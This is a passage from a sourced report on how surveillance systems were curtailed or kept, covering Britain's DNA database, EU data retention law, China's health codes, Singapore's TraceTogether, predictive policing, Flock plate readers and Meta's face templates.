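In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *S and Marper v. the United Kingdom* that keeping the material had violated their right to private life. The judges accepted that DNA helps to solve crimes, but objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power, which applied regardless of the offence or the suspect's age and had no time limit. They also thought it stigmatising to treat people the courts had cleared the same way as convicts. No other legal system in the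 Council of Europe, the 47-country body to which the court belongs, gave the police such a broad power. Scotland, for example, kept the DNA of unconvicted adults only if they had been charged with violent or sexual offences, and only for three years unless a court extended the period.

The ruling obliged Britain to change the law but left the details to Parliament. The Labour government proposed keeping the profiles of unconvicted adults for six years, and Parliament agreed just before the 2010 election. The coalition never brought that law into force. It passed the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 instead, which follows the Scottish model more closely:

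| Person | How long the police may keep the profile and fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Adult convicted of a recordable offence | Indefinitely |
| Under-18 with one minor conviction | Five years, or longer after a prison sentence |
| Charged with a serious offence but not convicted | Three years, and a court can add two |
| Arrested for a serious offence but not charged | Three years, if an independent commissioner agrees |
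| Arrested or charged over a minor offence but not convicted | No longer than the case lasts |

The last three rows apply to people with no earlier conviction. Police chiefs can keep material for longer on grounds of national security. For everyone, including convicts, the police must normally destroy the sample itself within six months.

By the time the new rules took effect in October 2013, the Home Office had counted 1,766,000 deleted profiles and 1,672,000 deleted fingerprint records. Laboratories had also destroyed 7,753,000 samples. The database shrank from about 7 million profiles in March 2012 to 5.7 million two years later. It had grown again to about 6.6 million by March 2020, but under the new rules an acquitted person's profile no longer stays there for life.

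Police and ministers had warned that deleting profiles would let criminals escape. The share of new crime-scene profiles that matched someone in the database was a little over 60 per cent both before and after the deletions. Some cases may have gone unsolved because of the deletions, but any effect was too small to show in the overall match rate.

The reform left out police photographs. In 2012 the High Court ruled that London's police had acted unlawfully in keeping pictures of two people without convictions, for much the same reasons as in *S and Marper*. By 2016 the Police National Database nevertheless held about 19 million photographs, and software could search more than 16 million of them by face. The next year the Home Office allowed people without convictions to ask the police to delete their pictures, though the police can refuse. The authorities therefore deleted unconvicted people's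 DNA automatically but kept many of their photographs, because deleting those depended on a request.

### The law that made companies keep records

The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. It required member states to make phone and internet companies store metadata about all their customers for six months to two years. Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework* lists what the companies had to keep: the source, destination, date, time, duration and type of each communication, the equipment used and the location of mobile phones. If a woman in Lyon called a clinic from her mobile, her phone company had to record both numbers, when she called, how long she talked and roughly where she was.

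The companies held the data, and the police requested what they needed. Congress later chose a similar arrangement for the NSA, except that American law did not make companies keep records specially for the agency.

Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the directive, as did more than 11,000 people in Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled it on 8 April 2014 because general and indiscriminate retention interfered disproportionately with privacy and data protection, according to *Towards new EU data retention rules*, a briefing for the European Parliament (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026). The directive covered everybody, including people with not even a remote link to serious crime. It did not require a court or other independent body to approve police access, and it did not tie the storage period to how useful the data was. It also did not require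 companies to keep the data inside the EU, where independent authorities could check its security.

The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, so a narrower law remained possible. The annulment also left in place the national laws implementing the directive. Austria's constitutional court struck down the Austrian law within three months. Britain's Parliament passed a replacement in a week that July, and in 2016 moved the power into the Investigatory Powers Act, which also covers bulk interception. A minister can now order companies to keep communications data for up to a year. The Act goes further than the directive did by including records of which internet services a device has contacted.

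In December 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that national laws could not require general retention to fight crime either. Many states kept such laws anyway or wrote new ones. Belgium's constitutional court annulled two, one after the other, and the country adopted a third in 2022. That law limits retention to chosen areas, but Berthélémy and Lund argue in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (2026) that these areas cover almost the whole country. Both work for digital rights groups that oppose data retention.

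The two briefings that González Vidal and Mildebrath wrote for the Parliament, including Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, show how far the countries had diverged by the summer of 2026:

| Country | Storage required for criminal investigations |
|---|---|
| Austria, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovenia | No general requirement |
| Germany | No requirement for traffic data in force since 2010 |
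| Estonia, Poland, Spain | 12 months |
| France | One to five years, depending on the data |
| Italy | One year for internet data and two for calls, but in practice six years for terrorism and organised crime |

In the countries without a general data retention requirement, police can still ask for data that companies keep for billing and other purposes, and can often use a "quick freeze", an order to preserve existing data once there is a suspicion. Campaigners consider this a good substitute. Police forces object that a company cannot freeze data it has already deleted.

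### Exceptions that grew

In 2020 the Court of Justice began to allow some general retention. A state facing a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security could order companies to keep everyone's metadata for a limited time. It could also order them to keep IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to fight serious crime.

According to Berthélémy and Lund, data retention under the national security exception is in effect permanent in France and Denmark. A legal scholar cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal says that French authorities have continuously affirmed a threat to national security since 1994. President Bush kept his secret order of October 2001 in force in much the same way.

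In 2024 the court went further in a case about France's agency against online piracy. It allowed general storage of IP addresses to fight even minor offences, provided that companies kept them strictly apart from other data, so that nobody could combine the records to reveal someone's private life. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general, who advises the judges, proposed extending this reasoning to all traffic and location data. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would let states require general retention if a "genuinely watertight separation" between types of data lasted for the whole storage period. He would still reject the Belgian rules at issue, because they lack such a separation and let companies decide too much. His opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

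Berthélémy and Lund object that Szpunar treats the states' refusal to follow the case law as a reason to relax it. If the judges agree with him, governments that defied the rulings and kept their laws will have gained by waiting. But Szpunar has a practical point. The present rules can force a company to keep several overlapping sets of data, one for each permitted purpose, and each set creates another risk of theft or misuse.

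Evidence that data retention works is still limited. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that police forces could not provide reliable statistics on how many cases had depended on retained data. The European Court of Human Rights wrote in 2024 that it had no doubt about the value of tracing communications, although "this point has not been demonstrated by any empirical data". The best evidence in favour is a 2026 study of 11 countries from 2000 to 2019, which Mildebrath and González Vidal describe. It found that crime fell, but only at least a year after a retention law took effect, and apparently because people felt watched rather than because the police caught more offenders. This deterrence may be a benefit, but the Court of Justice had identified the feeling of being watched as one of the harms of retention in 2014.

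Even long storage periods may add little. Figures from 2011 suggest that about 70 per cent of the data the police requested was no more than three months old, and about 90 per cent no more than six. Germany's present government has chosen a shorter period, with a bill that would make internet providers store IP addresses for three months. *Sicherheit versus Freiheit* (Kurmann, 2026) counts this as the country's third attempt to introduce data retention. Experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a hearing in October, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (Piratenpartei, 2026) shows that it was still before parliament in mid-November.

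Most EU governments want a new EU-wide data retention law. Some would extend it to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to heise online's *Data Retention*. According to a Council of the EU paper, the Commission planned to finish assessing the options in early 2026 and might then propose a law by mid-year. By July, the Commission had published neither the assessment nor a proposal, and at least one influential member state had reservations.

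### Why the endings differed

Britain's identity register came closest to being dismantled. One government controlled the database and could destroy every copy and prove that it had. But the register was so new that it offers little evidence about systems people depend on, and citizens have stayed free of such a register partly because a second scheme failed 15 years later.

The DNA deletions are better evidence that a reversal can last. The police used the database daily and wanted to keep the profiles, yet a court ruling led Parliament to remove a quarter of them, and the limits on keeping unconvicted people's DNA have held for 13 years under governments of both main parties. The ruling covered only DNA and fingerprints, so Parliament legislated only on those, and the police kept the photographs.

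The Court of Justice issued the broadest ruling of the three but had the least control over what happened next. It could annul the directive in a day, but ending the surveillance took separate decisions in 28 countries. Governments and police forces there mostly wanted to keep the data, and the companies still had equipment that could store it. The 2014 ruling had a lasting effect in Austria and Slovenia, where national courts quickly struck down the retention laws and the parliaments have not restored general retention. In much of the rest of Europe, national laws replaced the directive.

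## Pandemic tracking: China's health codes and Singapore's TraceTogether

The systems that China and Singapore built to track Covid-19 covered nearly everyone, whereas Britain's identity register held the details of only 15,000 people when the government destroyed it. People in China and Singapore needed the systems for ordinary errands. Both governments stopped using them to control movement once they gave up trying to contain the virus, without a change of regime in either country. Singapore deleted almost all the data, while in China the outcome varied by city or province.

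### How the colour codes worked

Chinese cities and provinces began issuing health codes in February 2020. Most people opened theirs in WeChat or Alipay, the messaging and payment apps that nearly everyone already used. Both apps required a real name and national identity number. Users entered where they had been in the past 14 days, and the local system gave them a QR code in one of three colours. According to *China's COVID Apps* (Zhong 2022), green generally meant healthy, yellow meant possible exposure and red meant infection. Airports, shopping malls and hospitals admitted only people with a green code.

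The colour depended on more than what people typed in. TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020) explains that national technical standards issued that April let local governments draw on test results, temperature checks, records of close contacts and data from phones that had stayed too long in risky areas. Officials also checked train and plane tickets. If a woman spent an afternoon in a district where an outbreak began the next day, her phone's location could turn her code yellow, and the guard at her office would then refuse her entry even though she had no symptoms.

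Each region chose which of these data to use, set its own risk levels and handled complaints about its own decisions. The standards described something like a library catalogue, through which one province could look up another's records, rather than a single national database. The drafters finished in 14 days, although a national standard normally takes about two years to negotiate. They also suggested that, after the pandemic, the codes could serve as a medical history for hospitals and elderly care. When the city of Hangzhou tried to expand its code in 2020, many residents objected.

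The travel card was a separate, national system that used data from the phone companies. A traveller entered a phone number, and the system checked whether that phone had been in a high-risk area in the past 14 days, a period the government later cut to seven. People needed a green arrow on the card to travel between provinces.

### The red codes in Henan

In June 2022 customers of several small banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings. Some set out for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest, and their health codes turned red. The city's anti-corruption authority found that two senior officials on its pandemic command had decided to turn the codes red and that three others had carried out the decision. According to the authority's figures in SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*, 446 of the 1,317 depositors affected had scanned codes at places in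 Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside Henan and had scanned Zhengzhou codes that other people had shared with them.

The city punished all five officials, according to Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022). But about three weeks later, more depositors found that their codes had turned red. Many told Sixth Tone that their codes turned green as soon as they called a city hotline (*Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022), which makes a medical reason unlikely.

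The officials in Zhengzhou had needed no new equipment or law. China's internet regulator had said in early 2020 that nobody should use pandemic data for other purposes, but this did not stop them. Snowden described this danger of a working system restrained only by policy, although here local officials misused it rather than a national leader.

### What China closed and what it kept

The Chinese government abandoned its "zero-Covid" policy in December 2022 after nationwide protests. The travel card went offline at midnight on 12 December, after 34 months, on the orders of the State Council, China's cabinet. Caixin's *China Unplugs Travel Tracking System as Covid Curbs Ease* (2022) reported that the operator would delete all user data. But the phone companies still know roughly where every phone is, because a mobile network cannot work without that information. Analysts quoted in Radio Free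 Asia's *China can still use big data to control citizens* said the state also still has access to data on people's movements.

The government gave no such order for the local health codes. It let local officials decide what to do with the data, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Messy Afterlife of China's Covid Data* (2023). A State Council document of 2021 had said that after the pandemic the codes should be destroyed or "properly handled", and the second option left plenty of room. The results varied:

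| Place | Code or apps | Pandemic data |
|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | Still accessible in August 2023 | The province says it deleted everything in early 2023 |
| Wuxi | The city shut more than 40 apps | The city says it destroyed a first batch of a billion records |
| Beijing | Merged into the city's services platform | The city promised "timely removal" |
| Guizhou | Merged into the province's services platform | Unclear |
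| Shanghai | Kept and expanded | Unclear |

Wuxi, a city of 7.5 million people in eastern China, said it had deleted a billion records from Covid tests, contact tracing and checks on travellers, or about 133 per resident. The city held a ceremony for the deletion and said it would invite auditors and notaries to make sure nobody could restore the data. It also banned the storage or transfer of Covid data, according to Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data*. CNN could not independently confirm the deletion, according to Gan's *Chinese city claims to have destroyed 1 billion pieces of personal data*.

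Even if Wuxi and Guangdong destroyed everything they held, other bodies may have copies, most worryingly the police. The South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code* cites a person close to one provincial capital's data system, who said that the pandemic data was unusually complete and was "likely" in a police database. The claim rests on that one anonymous source, and nobody outside the government can check it. Jiang and Zheng (2023), in *Personal Information Protection and Privacy Policy Compliance of Health Code Apps*, read the privacy policies of 30 provincial apps and found that 22 promised to delete or anonymise personal data after a set period, but only two promised to tell third parties to do the same. In August 2023, eight months after people had stopped needing a green code to travel, they could still open the health code apps of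 all 31 mainland regions.

Shanghai never intended to close its code, Suishenma. In December 2022 the city's big data centre said the code was useful for more than pandemic control. By the following July, people could use it in more than 400 public hospitals and on 1,560 public transport lines (Shanghai Daily, *Shanghai upgrades standards of city-level QR codes*, 2023). By December 2025 it had 88 million users, and a developer had just won a city prize for letting them use it to enter the local Legoland (Zhu, *Shanghai's Suishenma Digitalizes City Life*, 2025).

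Most of these uses look harmless, and many people probably find the code convenient. But Shanghai has kept the parts of the system that would take longest to rebuild: tens of millions of registered users and thousands of places equipped to scan their codes. To restrict movement again, the city would mainly have to bring back the colour ratings.

The rest of China's surveillance did not depend on the pandemic and continued after it. The state runs a vast network of cameras, collects DNA and monitors what people do online, and WeChat and Alipay tie their users to national identity numbers. The end of the health checks let people again enter a shop or board a train without showing a code, but it did little to stop the state from following a particular person.

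### Singapore's promise about the police

Singapore's main system, TraceTogether, worked through a phone app or a small portable token. Devices near each other exchanged Bluetooth signals, and each kept an encrypted record of the others for 25 days. When someone tested positive, the health ministry downloaded that person's record and contacted the people in it. TraceTogether did not log locations, but a companion system, SafeEntry, recorded people's visits to shops, workplaces and other premises. The government said that digital tools had cut the average time to trace contacts from four days to less than a day and a half.

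Few people signed up at first, partly because of privacy worries. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, promised that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. Take-up rose to almost 80 per cent of residents, which Manila Bulletin's *Singapore admits police can access contact tracing data* (2021) attributes to such assurances and to a decision to make TraceTogether compulsory in places such as malls.

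On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told parliament that the police could obtain "any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data" for criminal investigations (Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The power came from the ordinary Criminal Procedure Code (CPC). The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, admitted that "I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier". Several ministers had given the same assurance since at least mid-2020, and Sylvia Lim, an opposition member, asked why nobody had corrected it for months (Lim (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*).

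In February, instead of restoring the original promise, the government had parliament pass an urgent law that let the police use the data for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The law took precedence over all others, including the Criminal Procedure Code, and officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law also required public agencies to stop collecting the data and delete it once the pandemic was over, according to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

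The police had hardly used the disputed power. Tan (2021), in his wrap-up speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, said that they had asked for TraceTogether data once, after a murder in May 2020, and had learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. Participation in TraceTogether rose from 78 per cent when Balakrishnan made his admission to more than 80 per cent four weeks later. But the government was making TraceTogether a condition of entering some public places, so participation is a poor measure of whether people still trusted it.

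### Shutting TraceTogether down

The shutdown took almost two years. The health ministry stopped uploading Bluetooth records in April 2022, and the government dropped the last check-in requirements that October. In February 2023 the health minister said that his ministry had deleted all identifiable contact-tracing data except data for one criminal case (Ong, 2023, *Opening Remarks by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung*). But he called the system "dormant", and the government was keeping the apps available and people's registration details on file in case a dangerous new variant appeared.

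The 2021 law had no fixed expiry date. The duty to delete data began only when a minister decided that Singapore no longer needed the systems. The minister set that date as 5 January 2024, about 15 months after the last compulsory check-ins. By 1 February the government had also deleted the registration details. It dismantled the servers behind both systems and withdrew the apps, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

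The police are keeping TraceTogether data from the 2020 murder case indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction years later. It is unclear what this data contains, since Tan had said the police obtained nothing useful.

*Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (Chng, 2024) estimates that about five million residents and ten million visitors had used the two systems. Chng welcomed the deletion but asked how anyone could know it had happened, and called for a published audit. The same question applies to Wuxi, although Singapore at least had a specific law requiring deletion and named the data it was keeping. Singapore kept some data and there has been no audit, but it has come close to dismantling a system that most of its people had used, and it is not known to have built a successor.

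### Why some governments deleted more than others

China and Singapore built these systems to contain an epidemic, and people no longer had to show their codes because both countries stopped trying to contain it. That change doesn't explain what happened to the data, since Wuxi and Shanghai stopped containment at the same time but made opposite choices about their data.

Cost explains part of the difference. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNN that local apps were difficult and expensive to manage and that the data had overwhelmed many local governments. Wuxi itself mentioned freeing up storage space. But Zha Yunfei, a scholar who had discussed the matter with officials, told Caixin that local governments might have little incentive to destroy data they hoped to use in other digital services. Storage costs matter less to a city that, like Shanghai, has found new uses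 for its system.

Public weariness probably mattered most for the travel card. People posted screenshots of their last logins, and Medical Xpress' *China retires major COVID tracking app as virus rules ease* (2022) quotes one who wrote, "Goodbye itinerary card, concerts here I come." In the same article, Schaefer pointed out that by retiring the card the government gained a great deal politically and lost only a quick way of keeping certain people at home. The card did nothing for its users except let them travel, so nobody missed it. People might want to keep a health code that also helped them see a doctor or ride the metro.

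The law mattered more in Singapore than in China. China's Personal Information Protection Law also requires organisations to delete data they no longer need, but Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, told the South China Morning Post that its enforcement provision "lacks real teeth". Singapore's ministers wrote a duty to delete into law to make up for breaking their own promise. Without the embarrassment of January 2021, deletion might have remained a pledge that a later minister could drop.

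The travel card and TraceTogether are good counterexamples to Ní Aoláin's warning that emergency powers become permanent, and to the claim that surveillance ends only when a regime falls. But an epidemic is an unusually favourable case, because a government can declare it over, as governments rarely do with terrorism, and most people will agree.

### Apps with little to delete

Norway withdrew its first contact-tracing app, Smittestopp, in June 2020, about two months after launching it. The app sent Bluetooth and GPS data to a central server. Norway's data protection authority objected that this was too intrusive when the country had so few infections, and the public health institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. At the end of the year Norway launched a new app that kept the contact records on people's phones.

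The new app used a design from Apple and Google, who had adopted an approach proposed by a group of European academics (Sapiezynski, Pruessing and Sekara, 2020, *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps*). Each phone broadcasts random codes that change every few minutes, and nearby phones store them. If a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the app publishes the keys that generated that user's codes. Every other phone downloads the keys, checks for matches, and warns its owner if it finds one. Because the matching happens on the phones, the health authority never learns who met whom.

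Storing records on phones does not by itself keep them from the police, who could order TraceTogether users to hand over their phones. Those records were useful to investigators because the government could link each user's random ID to a name and telephone number. Apple and Google's design also stores records on phones, but it has no list linking IDs to people, so a phone taken by the police would contain only strings of random numbers.

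The drawback is that human contact tracers cannot use the records either, and Bluetooth often misjudges distance and can register a neighbour through a wall. Even so, researchers cited by Jiang and Zheng estimated that the app used in England and Wales, which used the same design, prevented about a million infections and 9,600 deaths in its first year. When the health service closed the app in April 2023, it had no central record of people's contacts to destroy.

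Some governments did not choose this restraint freely. Britain, Norway, Australia and Singapore started with more intrusive designs and found that their apps did not work properly on iPhones, according to Sapiezynski and colleagues. Britain and Norway switched to the companies' design within months, so two private firms did much to limit what those governments could collect.

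## AI systems switched off by cities, police and companies

American police forces have mostly obtained their AI monitoring tools from outside suppliers, so a city can often shut one down by cancelling a contract. Since 2019 Chicago and Los Angeles have dropped crime-prediction software, San Diego has shut down two camera networks, and more than 200 cities and counties have ended or suspended contracts with Flock, a supplier of licence plate readers. Facebook deleted more than a billion face templates. But some of these tools came back through another supplier or under looser rules, and France revived a camera trial after its legal basis had expired.

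### Chicago's risk scores

Predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. In 2012 the Chicago police began scoring people for their risk of shooting someone or being shot within the next 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores from records without names, and the police matched each score to a person. The formula counted, among other things, how often someone had been shot or assaulted and how often the police had arrested them for violence or illegal weapons, and it gave younger people higher scores.

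The police scored everyone they had arrested for any offence in the previous four years. By July 2018 that was 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Someone arrested for speeding could have a score, while a man who had been shot but never arrested had none, because the police had no identification number for him. The list is a borderline case of mass surveillance, like Britain's DNA database.

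The police said the scores helped them find people in danger and offer them social services before anyone was hurt. They could also use the scores to choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. The inspector general found the scores unreliable for either purpose. The police had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and the formula treated an arrest as proof of guilt even if a court had acquitted the person. Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside body could see the scores, but the county sheriff, the prosecutors and the mayor's office had received some. One police intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was a gang member, but the department's data showed that only about 16 per cent were.

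Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment* cites a 2017 newspaper investigation that found 85 per cent of the people with the highest score were African American. The police replied that race was not a determining factor in the formula. Both statements can be true because the formula relied on arrests, and African Americans accounted for 72.5 per cent of the department's arrests in 2016 but about 30 per cent of the city's population.

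Chicago closed its scoring programme on 1 November 2019, a month after $3.8 million in federal grants ran out. The police had no plan for continuing without the grants and had not obtained the algorithm from the university. The ACLU of Illinois pointed instead to years of public criticism and a study that found the scores ineffective. The programme probably closed when it did because the grants ended, and the criticism gave the police little reason to seek more funding. The police kept the arrest records and the programme of warning visits that the scores had helped to guide, and said they might build a similar tool in future.

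### Los Angeles: LASER and PredPol

Operation LASER, one of two systems the Los Angeles police used, gave people points for their criminal history and contacts with the police. Under the original rules, a gang member on parole with a past handgun arrest and a violent crime on his record started with 20 points. Each police area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers as "chronic offenders" and circulate bulletins about them.

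The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that many areas had not followed the rules. The database listed 637 people. Of those with detailed records, 44 per cent had no more than one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest involving a gun. Another 112 people in the database had no points, apparently because detectives or patrol officers had suggested their names.

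The second system, PredPol, predicted where crimes would happen and used no information about individuals. It searched ten years of crime records for patterns and marked small boxes on a map where someone was most likely to steal a car, or something from one, in the next 12 hours. Officers drove to those areas when they had time.

PredPol had the better evidence in its favour. In an experiment in three Los Angeles areas, patrols that followed the software's predictions reduced crime by 7.4 per cent, about twice as much as patrols that followed human analysts' predictions. A second study found no significant change in the share of arrests that involved minorities. But the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, objected that PredPol and LASER both relied on data collected through racial profiling and disproportionately targeted poor people and people of colour, according to Courthouse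 News. The news site The Markup later tested the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than one in 200 matched a crime later reported.

The inspector general could not tell whether PredPol or LASER had reduced crime in everyday use. About three-quarters of the visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so most officers were probably driving past. LASER also marked out zones for extra patrols, and up to a third of the police time recorded there came from cars parked at police stations. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside the zones and 4 per cent outside them.

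The Los Angeles police ended LASER in April 2019, a month after the inspector general's report, and PredPol a year later. According to BuzzFeed News, the police chief, Michel Moore, attributed the second decision to the pandemic's effect on the budget and denied that activists had influenced it. The department had used PredPol for free in 2019, but Moore now expected it to cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", as quoted in The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). He might have found the money if there had been no campaign against PredPol.

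The department continued to use crime data to plan patrols. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and its engineers and some of its patents went to SoundThinking, which already sold police its own software for directing patrols.

Other cities gave up on predictive policing too. Hagerstown, Maryland, cancelled a $15,000-a-year service in 2018 because crimes reported at a police station had skewed the predictions, according to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*. New Orleans banned predictive policing in December 2020, and Oakland did so a month later. These decisions show that police forces will give up AI tools, but the tools were fairly simple formulas whose benefits nobody had clearly shown, and a police chief would find it harder to give up one that regularly solved murders.

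### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego switched off one camera network in 2020 and a second in 2026. Around 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors to measure traffic and find free parking spaces. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the campaign group PANA reposted, reports that the city's sustainability department proposed the project. The police took more than a year to realise that about 3,000 streetlights contained cameras.

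In 2018 officers began using the recordings to investigate crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. But residents had not agreed to police cameras, and civil rights groups and technology experts formed a coalition against the cameras. The network was off by late summer 2020.

The coalition also won a local law that required the council to approve surveillance equipment. The law forced a public decision on a successor to the first network but did not prevent it. In 2023 the council approved 500 new streetlight cameras, combined with Flock's licence plate readers. This time the cameras were openly for the police, who had found the same use for the old network.

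The council ended the second network on 16 November 2026 by seven votes to none, with two members absent. Many residents feared that the data would help the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), several members changed sides around the time it emerged that an officer might have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim.

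By noon the next day, all police officers had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. That Friday, Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its service. The police are keeping recordings they had already saved as evidence, and the city is working with Flock to delete the rest. Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras, has agreed to remove them. If it does, San Diego will have dismantled more of the system than it did in 2020. But only a few weeks have passed, and the council can still approve a third network.

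### The cities that left Flock

A licence plate reader photographs every passing vehicle. Software reads the plate and stores it with the time and place for weeks or months (DeFlock The USA, *San Diego Ends Flock Contract*, 2026). Police can look up where a car has been or get an alert when a wanted one passes. Most of the drivers are not suspected of anything, but the database may show that one of them visited a clinic on Monday and a lawyer on Thursday. Flock's customers can also share data, so an officer in Texas may be able to search records from cameras in Illinois.

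Police say the license plate readers help them recover stolen cars and solve serious crimes. Flock claimed in 2024 that its technology helped solve about a tenth of all reported crime in the United States. Johnny Nhan, a criminologist who oversaw the research behind that figure, later told the news site 404 Media that police records were too varied and incomplete for a meaningful statistical analysis. The readers surely help solve some crimes, but the one-tenth figure is not a reliable measure of how many.

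Secure Justice, a campaign group in California, keeps the best available count of cancellations. By the end of August 2026 it had recorded 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them that August, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The total includes suspensions and contracts that a city let expire. Secure Justice warns in its *Flock Termination Tracker* that the dates usually refer to a vote or announcement, and cameras may stay on for some time afterwards.

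The tracker does not record new contracts or renewals, so it cannot show whether Flock's network has shrunk overall. Flock said in 2025 that more than 5,000 police agencies used its products. By that count, the 214 departures amount to about 4 per cent of its police customers. Other customers made long commitments, such as Johnson City, which signed a ten-year agreement in 2025.

Reports of police abuse did much to speed up the cancellations. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted an officer on 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock data. Errors also contributed. An audit in Los Angeles found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen. Opposition came from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said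 that a trip to a roadside shop was "really none of the government's damn business".

| Place | What it decided in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | The police said in July that they would not renew the contract, over who owns the data | Still negotiating with Flock in September |
| Atlanta | The mayor ordered a 30-day review in August | The wider metropolitan area had about 5,000 readers at the time |
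| Tempe, Arizona | Switched off all 33 readers in August | The city says it will not hire another supplier |
| Texas | The governor stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras | El Paso and several smaller places ended their own contracts |
| Florida | The transport department barred all plate readers from state highways | Several sheriffs gave up Flock on other roads too |
| San Diego | The council ended the network in November | Officers lost access within a day |

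Tempe's decision went further than most because the city also ruled out a replacement, as Centers reported in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (2026). Some cities have switched to Flock's competitors, but privacy experts told Diaz (2026), in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, that these companies are no better. A city that switches may get different rules on data sharing, but its new readers still record everyone who drives past.

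Cancelling a contract with Flock doesn't always stop its cameras. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service*, reported that some police departments had unplugged or removed the cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests to take them down. Flock owns the equipment it installs, so a city may depend on the company to remove it even after the contract ends.

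Flock has been slower than its customers to act on abuse. In October its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said the company had never dropped a customer over abuse, though it would "fire" one that knowingly broke the law (Constantin, 2026, *Flock’s CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*). Eight officers had reportedly misused the system in DeKalb County, which covers part of Atlanta, but the county rejected a proposal for an independent board to oversee such tools.

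Fear of blame usually protects surveillance, but after the scandals over Flock it gave council members in some cities a reason to remove the cameras. If they kept them, they could expect to be blamed the next time an officer used the cameras to stalk someone.

### Facebook's face templates

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features, and searches a database for similar templates. Facebook used it to suggest the names of people in photos that users uploaded. By November 2021, more than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned the feature on. That month its parent company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut the feature down and delete more than a billion people's templates.

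Jerome Pesenti, then Meta's head of AI, said that society had growing concerns about the technology and that regulators had yet to provide clear rules. He also acknowledged that blind users would lose a feature that told them which friends appeared in a photo. Meta also had financial reasons. Since 2008, Illinois has allowed people to sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent, and earlier in 2021 a judge had approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook users there. Texas sued over the same feature three months after the announcement, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

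Meta kept DeepFace, the software behind the feature, and said it might use face recognition in other products. In October 2024 it began testing the technology to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. These users could submit a video of themselves, and Meta said it would delete the face data after the check.

In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature for its smart glasses, known internally as "Name Tag", that would identify people the wearer looked at. An internal document suggested launching it while civil society groups were busy with other concerns. The feature would affect people who had never used Facebook and had no chance to refuse. Meta did lose data when it deleted its face templates in 2021, but it could make new ones from the billions of users' photos it has.

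### City bans on face recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition. Boston, Portland in Oregon and others followed in 2020. Supporters of the bans argued that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people and that it could identify everyone at a protest. Police replied that the software gave them leads they could not get otherwise and that an officer would always check a match before making an arrest. That safeguard had not prevented Detroit police from arresting Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after a false match.

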